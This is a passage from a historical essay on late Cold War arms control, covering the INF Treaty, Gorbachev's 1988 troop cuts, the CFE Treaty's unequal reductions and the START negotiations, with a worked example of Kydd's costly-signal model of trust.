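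The Soviet Union first responded by building more. In the year after it walked out of the talks, it started more than 10 new SS-20 bases, the most in any year since 1977. Andropov, Chernenko and, for almost two years, Gorbachev all rejected the zero option while American missiles were arriving. A Soviet historian made a similar point in *A Resolution for the World*, published in the Los Angeles Times in January 1988, and concluded that Gorbachev had faced much harder decisions than Reagan.

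Washington was also firmer about deploying its missiles than about the zero option. In July 1982 the American negotiator Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva. Each side would have had 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would have given up the Pershing II. Moscow rejected the compromise in September, although the Soviet Union would have kept 225 SS-20 warheads in Europe and 90 launchers in Asia. In March 1983 Reagan offered equal limits above zero, and his negotiators suggested limits of between 50 and 450 warheads. At Reykjavik he was willing to leave each side 100 warheads. The United States got the zero option partly because the Soviet Union had turned down so many offers that would have let it keep some of its missiles.

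Wittner gives the credit to the anti-nuclear movement instead. He explains convincingly why Washington proposed the zero option and kept negotiating. Public opposition also affected American strategic weapons. Congress funded only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration wanted, which made a treaty on Soviet land-based missiles more attractive. But if the protesters had stopped the deployment in Europe, Gorbachev would have had no Pershing IIs to remove by treaty. A treaty like this one probably needed the American missiles in place, but they had been there for more than three years before Moscow offered it.

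### Whether Reagan was ready for a partner

The evidence that Reagan sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons is very good. In 1981 he drafted a letter to Leonid Brezhnev that mentioned a world without them, but Haig persuaded him not to send it. Fischer, in *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty*, cites a count of about 150 times Reagan called for abolition as president. Wilson was sceptical when he first read this argument, but has become more convinced as he has worked on the records.

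Reagan's behaviour after Reykjavik is better evidence than his speeches that he was serious about abolition. On 3 November 1986 he signed a secret directive asking the Joint Chiefs and the CIA to study how the country could manage without long-range ballistic missiles within a decade. When he met the Chiefs on 19 December, they listed the difficulties, including an estimated $180 billion that the army alone would need to speed up its modernisation. Reagan insisted that he was serious. He had little reason to order such a study, or to defend it in private, if his talk had been only for show.

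At the same meeting he said that the Soviets could "join us in arms reduction or lose an arms race". Reagan thought that American strength would persuade Moscow to disarm, so his firmness and his wish to abolish nuclear weapons were parts of one policy.

Thatcher believed in nuclear deterrence and had supported the zero option because she thought it would fail. A president who shared her view might have looked for new conditions in 1987, though Shultz's warning suggests that this would have been damaging. Reagan had no such doubts and was willing to override her and much of his own party. But SDI was part of his hope of eliminating nuclear weapons, and he would not give it up for a treaty. He and Gorbachev could agree on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 because Gorbachev had stopped asking him to give up SDI in return.

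## The 1988 troop cuts and the CFE Treaty

The INF Treaty did not cover the armies in Europe, which cost the Soviet Union far more than the missiles did. Moscow had made its first concession on those armies a year earlier, in September 1986, when 35 states, including both superpowers, agreed at a conference in Stockholm to warn each other of large military exercises and to admit foreign inspectors who wanted to check on them. This made it harder to disguise preparations for an attack as an exercise. The agreement did not require anyone to give up weapons, but the Soviet Union had never before accepted on-site inspection of conventional forces. Zubok, in Boston Review, considers this precedent essential to carrying out the INF Treaty.

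Economic strain is a poor explanation of the Stockholm agreement, because admitting inspectors saved no money. The distrust of secrecy that Zubok traces to Chernobyl explains it better. The agreement also prepared the way for the CFE Treaty, which required 22 states to declare their weapons, more than 200,000 in total, and let one another check the declarations.

### From a mutual offer to a unilateral cut

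At the Moscow summit of May 1988, Gorbachev proposed that NATO and the Warsaw Pact each withdraw 500,000 troops from their forces in Europe. American officials replied that they had seen nearly all of his programme before and had largely rejected it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Moscow Summit : Gorbachev Proposes Cut in NATO, Warsaw Pact Forces*. In June Georgy Arbatov, who directed the Soviet institute for the study of the United States, advised Gorbachev to expect nothing more from Reagan before the presidential election, and cautiously suggested that the Soviet Union might reduce its tanks in Europe without waiting for NATO.

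Gorbachev took up the idea at the end of October. He told a few advisers that he wanted to give a speech at the United Nations that would be "Fulton in reverse", a reference to Winston Churchill's 1946 speech in Fulton, Missouri, about an iron curtain across Europe. On 3 November Gorbachev raised the subject with the Politburo after it had finished its planned business. Chernyaev (1988) wrote in his diary that Gorbachev was clearly nervous.

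Gorbachev asked his colleagues why the country needed an army of six million. He asked how the West could believe that Soviet doctrine was defensive when the Soviet forces in East Germany included powerful tank units and pontoon troops, who build floating bridges for an advancing army. He also worried that a political crisis in Hungary might lead to Soviet troops being "driven out" rather than leaving voluntarily. Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, said very tensely that no government could fulfil the next five-year plan without the cuts. Everyone agreed. Gorbachev made clear only near the end of the discussion that he meant unilateral reductions.

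The National Security Archive writes that Gorbachev kept the Politburo out of decisions on the scale of the cuts and never gave it the full numbers. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Politburo of the Central Committee* (1988) suggest that this is slightly too strong. At the meeting, on 27–28 December, Gorbachev reminded his colleagues that they had discussed the figure of 500,000 troops in the Defence Council and had considered the matter in the Politburo. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, said the Defence Council had made its decision on 9 November. The Politburo therefore probably knew the main figure before the speech, even if a smaller group decided the cuts in divisions and tanks.

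### What Gorbachev announced

On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev said that the Soviet Union would make the cuts whatever happened in the talks then under way in Vienna. The figures come from the text in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Address* (1988).

| Forces | Reduction by 1991 |
| --- | --- |
| All Soviet armed forces | 500,000 troops |
| Soviet forces in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary | 50,000 troops, 5,000 tanks and six tank divisions, with assault landing and river-crossing units |
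| All Soviet forces in Europe, including those above | 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft |
| Soviet forces in Asia | A "significant" cut, and the return of most troops from Mongolia |

The cuts fell most heavily on the units that an invasion of Western Europe would have needed. *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, put the number of Soviet tank divisions in Eastern Europe at 14, so Gorbachev was removing more than 40 per cent of them but only about 10 per cent of the troops. The Warsaw Pact would still have a large advantage in tanks and artillery, which the British minister William Waldegrave told Parliament would fall from about 3 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1 (Hansard, 1988).

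Sceptics asked whether the 500,000 troops to be cut would be real soldiers. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* put total Soviet strength at 5,096,000 and pointed out that a shrinking pool of recruits was making such a large force hard to maintain. It also asked whether Moscow would merely disband construction brigades. According to the December minutes, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the 500,000 were all regular troops and that the Soviet Union would also remove 100,000 construction troops, so that it could stop drafting students. Shevardnadze wanted to announce 600,000, but Gorbachev refused because he did not want foreigners to start counting construction troops when they compared the two sides' armies.

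### Akhromeyev and the generals

Marshal Akhromeyev resigned as chief of the General Staff on the day of the speech. He had opposed unilateral cuts in conventional forces, according to Deseret News (1988), but a foreign ministry spokesman said that he supported Gorbachev's proposals and was leaving because of poor health. Few American experts believed the spokesman's account. The Los Angeles Times' *Political Impact of Soviet Decision Weighed* reported that almost all of them thought Gorbachev had won a bitter fight with the military.

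The Politburo records show no such fight, though one could have taken place elsewhere. Akhromeyev also stayed on as one of Gorbachev's main military advisers, which would be odd if he had resigned in open protest. Most likely, he did not want to direct a reduction he had advised against but was still willing to serve Gorbachev. Poor health may have been both a real reason and a convenient one.

Other officers were more openly worried. In February 1988 General Ivan Tretyak, who commanded the air defence forces, warned that Khrushchev's troop cuts of the late 1950s had done terrible damage to the country's defences. The Los Angeles Times' *Young General to Head Soviet Armed Forces* says that the issue of the army newspaper *Red Star* that reported Akhromeyev's replacement also contained letters from career officers who feared for the country's security and their own futures. Chernyaev had advised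 Gorbachev to arrange housing for the officers who would lose their posts. The National Security Archive says that Gorbachev never fully followed this advice, and that the officers' anger contributed to the August 1991 coup.

At the December Politburo meeting, Yazov insisted that the entire armed forces regarded the cuts "with understanding". Shevardnadze questioned the defence ministry's plans for carrying them out. Gorbachev had promised that the divisions left in Eastern Europe would have a clearly defensive structure, but the ministry proposed only a "more defensive" posture. It also wanted "permissible" openness about the withdrawals, and Shevardnadze asked what that meant. He warned that the West would notice every difference between Gorbachev's speech and the result.

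*The Soviet Turn Toward Conventional Force Reduction* (Gelman, 1989), a RAND study for the US Air Force, described the reorganisation a year later. Each remaining tank division was to have two tank regiments and two motorised infantry regiments. This greatly reduced the threat of a sudden attack, but Gelman was uneasy about the artillery, on which Soviet statements were contradictory. He suspected that the General Staff wanted to modernise the remaining divisions and preserve some of their ability to attack.

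Gorbachev himself disrupted those plans in July 1989 by insisting on the early release of 176,000 drafted students, many of whom held specialist posts. Yazov complained that more than 700 tanks and 900 infantry fighting vehicles in the forces abroad would have no crews. William Odom later argued that the unilateral cuts began the decay of the Soviet military, according to RFE/RL's *Russia* (1999). The students' release is some evidence for this, because it weakened units that the original cuts had left in place.

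### Kydd's model of reassurance

Gorbachev told the Politburo in December that the cuts had answered Western critics who said that new thinking was only talk and that Moscow had not withdrawn "a single tank". In the article *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and the book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd uses a model to explain why such an action can persuade when a speech cannot.

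In the model, when a rival cooperates, a trustworthy government prefers to cooperate too, while an untrustworthy one prefers to exploit the rival. Neither government knows which type it faces. Suppose a trustworthy government values mutual disarmament at 4, staying armed while its rival disarms at 3, a continued arms race at 2 and disarming alone at 0. Let *p* be the probability that its rival is trustworthy and will disarm too. Disarming is then worth 4*p* on average, and staying armed is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The government should disarm only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. With less trust than that, two governments that both prefer mutual disarmament can remain in an arms race.

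When two states distrust each other, one may overcome the distrust by first making a limited concession, which Kydd calls a costly signal. The concession must be large enough that an untrustworthy state would not make it just to lull its rival, but small enough that a trustworthy state would dare to make it without a promise of anything in return. Kydd interprets Gorbachev's concessions, including the cuts of December 1988, as costly signals.

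Bayes' rule gives the effect of a signal on the rival's beliefs. Suppose that Washington begins with a probability of 0.3 that Moscow is trustworthy. It thinks that a trustworthy Soviet Union would make the cut with probability 0.9 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.1. After the cut, the probability that Moscow is trustworthy is

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

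The cut raises Washington's trust from well below the two-thirds it needed to disarm to above that level. But this result depends on giving a hostile state only a 0.1 probability of making the cut, on the assumption that it would find the cut too great a sacrifice. The assumption fails if the hostile state is bankrupt, because it might cut its army to save money. If the probability is 0.5, Washington's trust rises only to about 0.44. If it is 0.9, the same as for a trustworthy state, Washington's trust stays at 0.3. The probability must be less than about 0.19 for the cut to bring Washington's trust above two-thirds.

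The speech surprised Washington. Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA analyst who was testifying to a Senate committee while Gorbachev spoke, said that anyone who had predicted a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops a week earlier "would have been told we were crazy". But a signal can be surprising without being informative. The change in trust depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. If they had been 0.09 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the cut would have been ten times less likely, but Washington's trust would still have risen to 0.79.

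In December 1988 Gorbachev told the Politburo that some Americans saw the Soviet concessions as "forced steps" by a country with no other option. He admitted that there was some truth in this view and feared that it would lead the Bush administration to offer nothing in return. He also insisted on keeping the economic reasons for the cuts secret, even from the Communist Party, because explaining them would have revealed the defence burden.

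Releasing 500,000 troops was therefore a weak signal of Gorbachev's intentions, since a hostile government with the same finances and shortage of recruits might well have done so too. The choice of units is better evidence, because a government that only wanted to save money could have started with infantry at home, or with the headquarters of units that existed mainly on paper, instead of tank divisions and bridge-builders in East Germany. Even so, the Warsaw Pact would keep more than twice as many tanks as NATO, so a patient hostile government could have made the same cut and still had the stronger army.

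### Equal ceilings and unequal cuts

The CFE talks opened in Vienna in March 1989 and dealt with the Warsaw Pact's remaining advantage in conventional forces. Cutting both sides by the same percentage would have preserved that lead. Under an equal ceiling, each side had to give up whatever it held above the same number, so the Warsaw Pact would have to cut more than NATO by the full amount of its lead.

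In November 1990 the Warsaw Pact declared 33,191 tanks. The treaty limited each side to 20,000, so the Pact had to give up 13,191, or 40 per cent. NATO declared 25,091 and needed to give up only 5,091 to reach the same limit, but its members chose lower national limits and accepted a cut of 5,949. The table uses figures from the Federation of American Scientists' *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty* and subtracts the required cuts from each side's holdings.

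| Weapon | Limit per alliance | Limit for one country | Warsaw Pact before | Warsaw Pact after | NATO before | NATO after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 33,191 | 20,000 | 25,091 | 19,142 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 26,953 | 20,000 | 20,620 | 18,286 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 42,949 | 30,000 | 34,453 | 29,822 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 8,372 | 6,800 | 5,939 | 5,939 |
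| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,701 | 1,701 | 1,736 | 1,736 |

Altogether the Warsaw Pact had to give up 34,665 weapons and NATO 12,914. The Soviet Union bore only part of the Pact's share. It declared 20,694 tanks and could keep 13,300, so it had to give up at least 7,394. If it kept its full allowance, its five remaining allies had to give up the other 5,797 tanks.

By then those allies were of little military use to Moscow. Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary had non-communist governments, and East Germany had joined West Germany and NATO six weeks before the signing, bringing its army's tanks into NATO's total. Negotiators had designed the treaty for parity between the two alliances, and its ceilings still treated the Warsaw Pact as one side. But with Eastern Europe lost, the Soviet Union could count only on its own 13,300 tanks, about 5,800 fewer than NATO would have.

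The Soviet military resisted limits on aircraft most strongly. The Warsaw Pact had over 2,000 more land-based combat aircraft than NATO, and Soviet negotiators wanted the limits to preserve this lead. They said NATO could build more if it wanted equality. They also tried to exclude interceptors and training aircraft because, they said, these did not support ground attacks. NATO argued that any aircraft able to drop bombs should count. The Soviet Union had already transferred 500 aircraft from ground to naval units. It said these were outside the treaty because NATO's carrier aircraft did not count either.

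As late as September 1990, Secretary of State James Baker suggested leaving aircraft for a later treaty. On 18 September, according to Porfirenko, Shevardnadze sent Gorbachev a report on urgent measures to finish the CFE Treaty and START. Shevardnadze and Baker then met in New York and agreed on a limit of 5,150 aircraft for any one country, which reflected what the Soviet High Command considered its minimum. A separate political declaration let the Soviet Union keep up to 400 land-based naval aircraft outside the limit. The generals could still win concessions when they and the diplomats negotiated detailed numbers, although they had been unable to do so over the SS-23 in 1987.

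### Tanks beyond the Urals

The treaty covered only weapons west of the Ural Mountains. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Letter of Transmittal*, each side had to destroy or convert the excess it had there either at signature or at entry into force, whichever was greater. The Soviet Union therefore had one fewer tank to destroy for each one it moved into Asia before the treaty was signed on 19 November 1990.

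When the signatories exchanged data in Vienna on 18 November, the Soviet totals were much lower than Western governments expected. American officials told President Bush that between 20,000 and 40,000 items were missing. Soviet diplomats answered that since 1989 their army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks and sent another 8,000 to units in Asia or to storage beyond the Urals. If those 8,000 had stayed in Europe, the Warsaw Pact would have had to give up 21,191 tanks instead of 13,191. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control*, written just before the exchange, put the number of tanks moved at 15,000 or more.

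The transfers broke no rule, and Moscow had not hidden them completely. Shevardnadze had listed them in a letter to Baker on 13 October, and the new chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, had discussed many of them at a Pentagon press conference. The Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty* gives several reasons for them, including the unilateral cuts, agreements to withdraw from Eastern Europe, and the military's wish to avoid destroying its weapons. The equipment from Eastern Europe had to go somewhere, and moving it past the Urals reduced the danger of a surprise attack, which was much of what NATO wanted from the treaty. But storing tanks instead of destroying them was a poor sign of trust, because the army could bring them back.

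Relabelling units was harder to defend. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the High Command transferred three motorised infantry divisions to the naval infantry, with 120 tanks, 234 artillery pieces and 753 armoured vehicles. It gave another 813 tanks to a new coastal defence force and 1,791 armoured vehicles to the Strategic Rocket Forces. All this equipment remained in Europe, but Soviet diplomats claimed it was exempt from limits and inspections. The 933 transferred tanks were only about 7 per cent of the Warsaw Pact's required cut, but the principle was more serious, because a state that could exempt a division by renaming it could evade the whole treaty. The dispute held up ratification until June 1991, when Moscow agreed to count the relabelled weapons.

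### Reform, savings and the loss of Eastern Europe

Gelman concluded that the Soviet economy was the main cause of the conventional cuts and that political gains in the West were "a useful byproduct". He did not have the Politburo records, but they largely support him. Gorbachev expected the announcement to impress the world, but on 3 November he said its most important purpose was to save perestroika, his programme of domestic reform. Even Ligachev, who wanted much less radical reform than Gorbachev, told the December meeting that "we need disarmament most of all" because military spending had prevented progress on the economy.

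Savings and reform are hard to separate as motives for the troop cuts. Gorbachev wanted the money, scientists, factories and young people that the army was taking. He complained that officials had even proposed lowering the conscription age to 17, and asked who would be left to carry out perestroika. Ligachev's support for the cuts suggests that a more conservative leader might also have reduced the army by 1988. But such a leader would have had less reason to cut units that frightened NATO, or to announce the cuts at the United Nations in a speech that promised every country freedom of choice.

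The collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments helps to explain why Moscow completed the CFE Treaty on such unfavourable terms. Gelman expected the collapse to push Moscow towards a "face-saving agreement" that would put its retreat in an international framework and bring some Western reductions in return. The treaty did both, and Germany also promised to limit its armed forces to 370,000. The collapse cannot explain the December 1988 cuts, which came six months before Solidarity won the Polish elections of June 1989. It may not explain the principle of unequal reductions either, since Arbatov was already recommending an end to the imbalances in June 1988.

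The reference article *CFE Treaty* is therefore probably right that these terms would have been inconceivable earlier, though some agreement on conventional forces might have been possible. Without the revolutions of 1989, Moscow would still have needed to save money, but its generals would have had a working alliance as leverage and no deadline for leaving Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Gorbachev's policy also helped cause those revolutions. In December 1988 he promised to withdraw thousands of the tanks that had kept the communist governments in power, and in 1989 he did not use the remaining tanks to save those governments.

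## Bush's 1989 review and the slow road to START

By the end of 1988 Gorbachev had signed the INF Treaty, accepted foreign inspectors and announced large unilateral troop cuts. He and Reagan had also agreed on the basic limits of START at the Washington summit in December 1987, but the treaty took more than three and a half years from then to complete. The delay suggests that change in Moscow was not enough to produce arms treaties. Reagan left office without a START treaty, and George H. W. Bush, who took over in January 1989, stopped the talks for about five months while his advisers considered how far to trust Gorbachev.

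### Who doubted Gorbachev

The most influential sceptic was Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser. He reasoned that the Soviet leadership would never have chosen Gorbachev unless he was a committed Marxist, and that Gorbachev wanted to revive the Soviet Union so that it could compete with the West. According to The National Interest's *George Bush and the Spring of 1989* (2014), an extract from a book by James Graham Wilson, Scowcroft thought Gorbachev's popularity made him "potentially more dangerous than his predecessors". Earlier Soviet leaders had eventually alarmed Western voters with some act of aggression, but Gorbachev had not.

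Concessions could hardly refute this argument, since a clever rival would make them too. In terms of Kydd's model, Scowcroft thought a hostile Soviet leader was nearly as likely as a friendly one to cut his army, so he learned little about Gorbachev's intentions from the cuts of 1988.

James Baker, the new secretary of state, was more open-minded. But he wrote to Bush in February 1989 that Gorbachev had "made a choice in arms control because there was a need for it", and that Washington would not help him by making hard choices easier to avoid. Baker attributed the earlier concessions to Soviet need rather than conviction, which implied that the United States could expect more of them by waiting. If Gorbachev had instead acted from conviction, waiting might weaken him.

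Bush and Scowcroft also disagreed with Reagan about nuclear weapons. They thought the West needed them as long as the Soviet army in Europe was much larger than NATO's. The title of the Heritage Foundation's *Bush Should Move Full Speed on Conventional Arms Limits, Slow on Nuclear* sums up the policy that many conservatives wanted. In an interview that spring, Reagan suggested that Bush was being too cautious.

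### What the review concluded

In February 1989 Bush ordered a review of relations with the Soviet Union. The White House wanted a strategy for the rest of the century by 15 March. Holdovers from the Reagan administration wrote a first version, which disappointed Scowcroft because it was vague and offered no new direction, according to the website Making the History of 1989. He then gave the job to two of his own staff, Robert Blackwill and Condoleezza Rice.

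The result was a presidential directive, *United States Relations with the Soviet Union* (1989). It suggested that "a new era may be now upon us" and that the United States might move "beyond containment" and bring the Soviet Union into the international system. But Moscow had to change first, and the conditions included a market economy and a democratic political system, according to Teaching American History's commentary on the directive. Officials had apparently drafted the directive by April, but Bush did not sign it until 22 September, more than three months after Solidarity had won the Polish elections.

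A separate review dealt with arms control. *Memorandum From Richard Davis of the National Security Council Staff* explains that officials looked for chances to put "a Bush imprint on START" and for American proposals that would harm the United States if accepted. They found at least one such proposal, a ban on mobile long-range missiles, which Washington was putting forward while Bush was asking Congress to fund two such systems.

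This work was useful, but it changed little at first. Scowcroft's *Note From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* advised Bush to keep the existing limit on missiles and bombers, the position on air-launched cruise missiles, and both positions on missile defence. Bush approved his negotiating positions on 19 June, and the talks resumed that week.

### The pause and the Malta summit

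Gorbachev tried to start serious discussions with Bush when they met in New York in December 1988, but Bush put him off. *Bush and Gorbachev at Malta* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2009) describes Gorbachev as frustrated by the pause. His aide Chernyaev called 1989 "The Lost Year", according to the website Weapons and Warfare. Baker's letter suggests that Gorbachev was right to fear that the new administration would see his concessions as forced.

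Events in Eastern Europe changed Bush's mind about meeting Gorbachev. In July 1989 he visited Poland and Hungary, where the reform communists Wojciech Jaruzelski and Miklós Németh urged him to reach out to Gorbachev because this would give them more room for change. Bush also met opposition leaders, and left worried that people in both countries would push for change as far as they could. He wrote in his memoirs that putting off a meeting with Gorbachev "was becoming dangerous". He feared disorder in Eastern Europe that the American and Soviet governments might fail to manage, not a Soviet attack. On the flight home he overruled his advisers and sent Gorbachev an invitation.

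The Berlin Wall was already open when Bush and Gorbachev met at Malta on 2 and 3 December. Bush's staff had prepared him to avoid arms control, which came sixth in his briefing book, well behind Central America. General Edward Rowny, an arms control adviser, told Baker that START offered "potential risks and few gains". Baker hoped the meeting would give the public a sense that Bush was "leading as much as Gorbachev".

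Gorbachev told Bush that the Soviet Union would never start a war, that it was ready to stop regarding the United States as an enemy, and that American troops should stay in Europe. Bush had expected him to demand their withdrawal, although Gorbachev had said several times in public that they should stay. Bush came home committed to an ambitious arms control programme before a summit in June 1990, and Rice wrote that "the bureaucracy must not get in the way".

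Savranskaya and Blanton argue that Bush's caution delayed disarmament by at least two years, until Gorbachev had lost the power at home to do his part. Bush's defenders can answer that the risk of delay was hard to see at the time. Two weeks before Malta, American intelligence agencies jointly judged Gorbachev "relatively secure" for the next two years, although the CIA's deputy director for intelligence dissented and predicted that he would progressively lose control. The pause also lasted only five months, while the negotiations that followed took 25. Whether Bush wasted those 25 months depends on the issues in dispute.

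### Missile defence and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The longest dispute was about SDI. Soviet negotiators would not sign START unless both sides promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for a fixed period. They first asked for 15 to 20 years and came down to 10 at Reykjavik, while the Americans eventually offered at most seven. In December 1987 the leaders issued a joint statement that each side interpreted differently, which left the disagreement unresolved.

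Yuri Nazarkin, who became the chief Soviet negotiator in April 1989, thought the demand was awkward because it meant signing one treaty about not leaving another. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, recalls telling Eduard Shevardnadze in February 1986 that Moscow should drop the demand and announce that it would leave START if the United States broke the ABM Treaty. Shevardnadze took notes but did not react. He adopted this approach when he met Baker in Wyoming in September 1989.

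American officials were not sure how much he had conceded. The Los Angeles Times' *Disagreement Seen on Soviet Concession* pointed out that a right to leave START would greatly reduce the value of the offer, and Rowny calls it a typical Soviet loophole in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. But every treaty of this kind already let a state withdraw if its supreme interests were at stake. Moscow had given up a binding promise in exchange for a threat to withdraw from START, which it did not carry out even when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

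Moscow therefore gave way on missile defence. This date is hard to reconcile with Podvig's view that Moscow had effectively stopped treating SDI as an obstacle by December 1987, since it kept up its formal demand for almost two years after that. By 1989 the demand probably mattered less to both sides. Soviet planners had approved their cheap countermeasures, and Henry Kissinger, on a visit in January, had told Gorbachev that Bush was less attached to SDI than Reagan. The Americans were arguing for the right to test weapons in space, but Scowcroft's papers for a June 1989 meeting show they expected to test their newest interceptor within the strict reading of the ABM Treaty until about March 1992. In January 1991 Bush narrowed SDI's aim to stopping small attacks.

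The United States had refused to sign START until Moscow dealt with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which Washington considered a violation of the ABM Treaty. In Wyoming, Shevardnadze also announced that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar completely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Gorbachev to Meet Next Year* (1989), Soviet officials noted pointedly that most of the movement had come from their side, and several American officials privately agreed.

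This seems to support Baker's belief that waiting would bring more concessions. However, Nazarkin had suggested the main concession three years before Bush's pause, so it may have resulted more from Nazarkin's promotion than from the American delay.

### Heavy missiles

The Soviet Union had 308 SS-18 missiles, each with ten warheads and room for decoys. The United States feared that the SS-18s could destroy American missiles in their silos. Moscow had proposed halving all strategic weapons. It agreed to halve the SS-18s but reduced its other missiles and bombers by less.

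Some American officials wanted Moscow to scrap all its heavy missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, because they expected Moscow to demand limits on modernising American missiles in exchange. Scowcroft's staff worried that reopening the number might lose them the 50 per cent cut they already had, and the Americans settled for that cut.

The rules for SS-18 missile silos caused a quarrel in October 1990. Baker and Shevardnadze agreed in New York that the Soviet Union could build new silos to replace ones it had eliminated. The Soviet military had asked for this without giving a reason. Nazarkin privately told his American counterpart, Richard Burt, that "internal political processes" might make new silos necessary, and Burt guessed that he meant Kazakhstan, which had 104 of the missiles and a strong anti-nuclear movement. Days later Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary, asked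 Dmitri Yazov in Moscow why he planned to move the silos. Yazov, who had no arms control experts with him, replied that he had no such plans. Cheney went home and said that the Russians had deceived Baker, and Shevardnadze and Yazov had to explain themselves in a formal letter.

Nazarkin suspects that Cheney was trying to damage the treaty. That may be true, but Yazov's answer would have made an official acting in good faith suspicious too. The episode also shows that Soviet officers were already preparing for the loss of a republic with nuclear weapons.

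### Cruise missiles at sea and on bombers

Moscow was weaker at sea and in the air, so it wanted limits there. In May 1989 Soviet officials told Baker that START was impossible without limits on cruise missiles carried by ships and submarines. The Americans replied that verifying such limits would require overly intrusive inspections of ships. Nazarkin and Burt informally discussed a compromise, and Nazarkin's superiors reprimanded him when the New York Times reported it. The two governments later adopted much the same idea. Each would declare its nuclear cruise missiles at sea every year and deploy no more than 880, but this commitment was not part of the treaty and neither side could inspect for compliance. Moscow gave up more in this compromise because it had wanted a legally binding limit.

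The Soviet Union won the argument over which air-launched cruise missiles to count. It wanted to count every nuclear-armed missile with a range above 600 km, because its fighters could intercept bombers no farther out than that. The Americans proposed 1,500 km, then 1,000 and then 800. Early on 19 May 1990, hours before he was due to leave Moscow, Baker accepted 600 km and promised that a new American missile with a range of 800 km would never carry a nuclear warhead.

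The rules for counting weapons on bombers favoured the United States much more. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it carried. Nazarkin considers this the biggest Soviet concession in the treaty. For bombers with long-range cruise missiles, the Soviet side wanted to count the largest number each could carry. It settled for ten on an American bomber and eight on a Soviet one, which had to fly farther without a base on the way.

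### Why 6,000 did not mean 6,000

START limited each country to 1,600 missiles and bombers and to 6,000 "accountable" warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. If the United States put 4,900 warheads on missiles, the most the treaty allowed, it would have 1,100 left for bombers. A hundred bombers with ten cruise missiles each would use 1,000 of these, and another hundred with 16 bombs each would count as only 100 warheads. The official total would be 6,000, but the country would have 4,900 + 1,000 + 1,600 = 7,500 warheads. It would have even more if some bombers carried more than ten cruise missiles, which was possible.

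In June 1989 Scowcroft sent Bush a staff paper with his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*. The staff expected the United States to keep more than 9,000 warheads under START, a cut of 25 to 30 per cent, although both governments had spoken of 50 per cent. They suggested saying less about deep reductions and more about stability, meaning that neither side should be tempted to strike first.

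The Soviet Union gave up more under the separate limits on missiles. The table combines figures from the staff paper and *START I Treaty*, a summary by PNND, a network of legislators.

| Limit for each side | Effect on the Soviet Union | Effect on the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles | Cut by about half | Cut by about 40 per cent |
| 1,540 warheads on 154 heavy missiles | Cut by half | None, as it had no heavy missiles |
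| 1,100 warheads on mobile land-based missiles | Less than the 1,600 it had proposed | None at once, as it had not deployed any |
| 3,600 tonnes of throw-weight, the total load the missiles could carry | Cut by about half | None, as its missiles could carry less than this |

The Americans dropped their demands for a ban on mobile missiles and for a limit of 3,000 to 3,300 warheads on all land-based intercontinental missiles. Scowcroft's staff had already judged that the warhead limit was hardly worth what it would take to get.

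### Inspection and the last two years

Verification was difficult partly because Washington wanted to detect virtually any cheating. The staff paper questioned this standard, arguing that 500 hidden weapons would probably make little difference if each side had 10,000, but could be decisive if each had 1,000. It suggested looking only for cheating large enough to matter militarily. The paper also warned that strict inspection would expose American bases to Soviet spying.

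By then Moscow was often more willing than the US Navy to admit inspectors. Savranskaya and Blanton blame Cheney and the navy for delaying the treaty after Malta. Both sides eventually accepted many kinds of on-site inspection, permanent monitoring at factories that assembled mobile missiles, and access to the data missiles transmitted during test flights.

The treaty also had opponents in Moscow. Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary for defence, argued at a meeting of the Big Five on 30 March 1990 that the country might not need START at all. A few days later the Washington Post described the talks largely as a series of Soviet concessions, and Baklanov cited the article as proof that the treaty served only American interests. Gorbachev overruled him. In Washington, Scowcroft often rejected the tentative deals that Burt had reached with Nazarkin.

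Several pressures eventually pushed the Americans to move faster. In February 1990, leading senators Sam Nunn and John Warner told Bush that Congress would not keep paying for his new missiles, the B-2 bomber and SDI without a major arms control breakthrough. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its START documents reports that after the Gulf War of early 1991, with the Soviet economy in steep decline, Bush told his officials to finish a treaty quickly. But he first wanted Moscow to settle the CFE dispute over relabelled units, which it did only in June.

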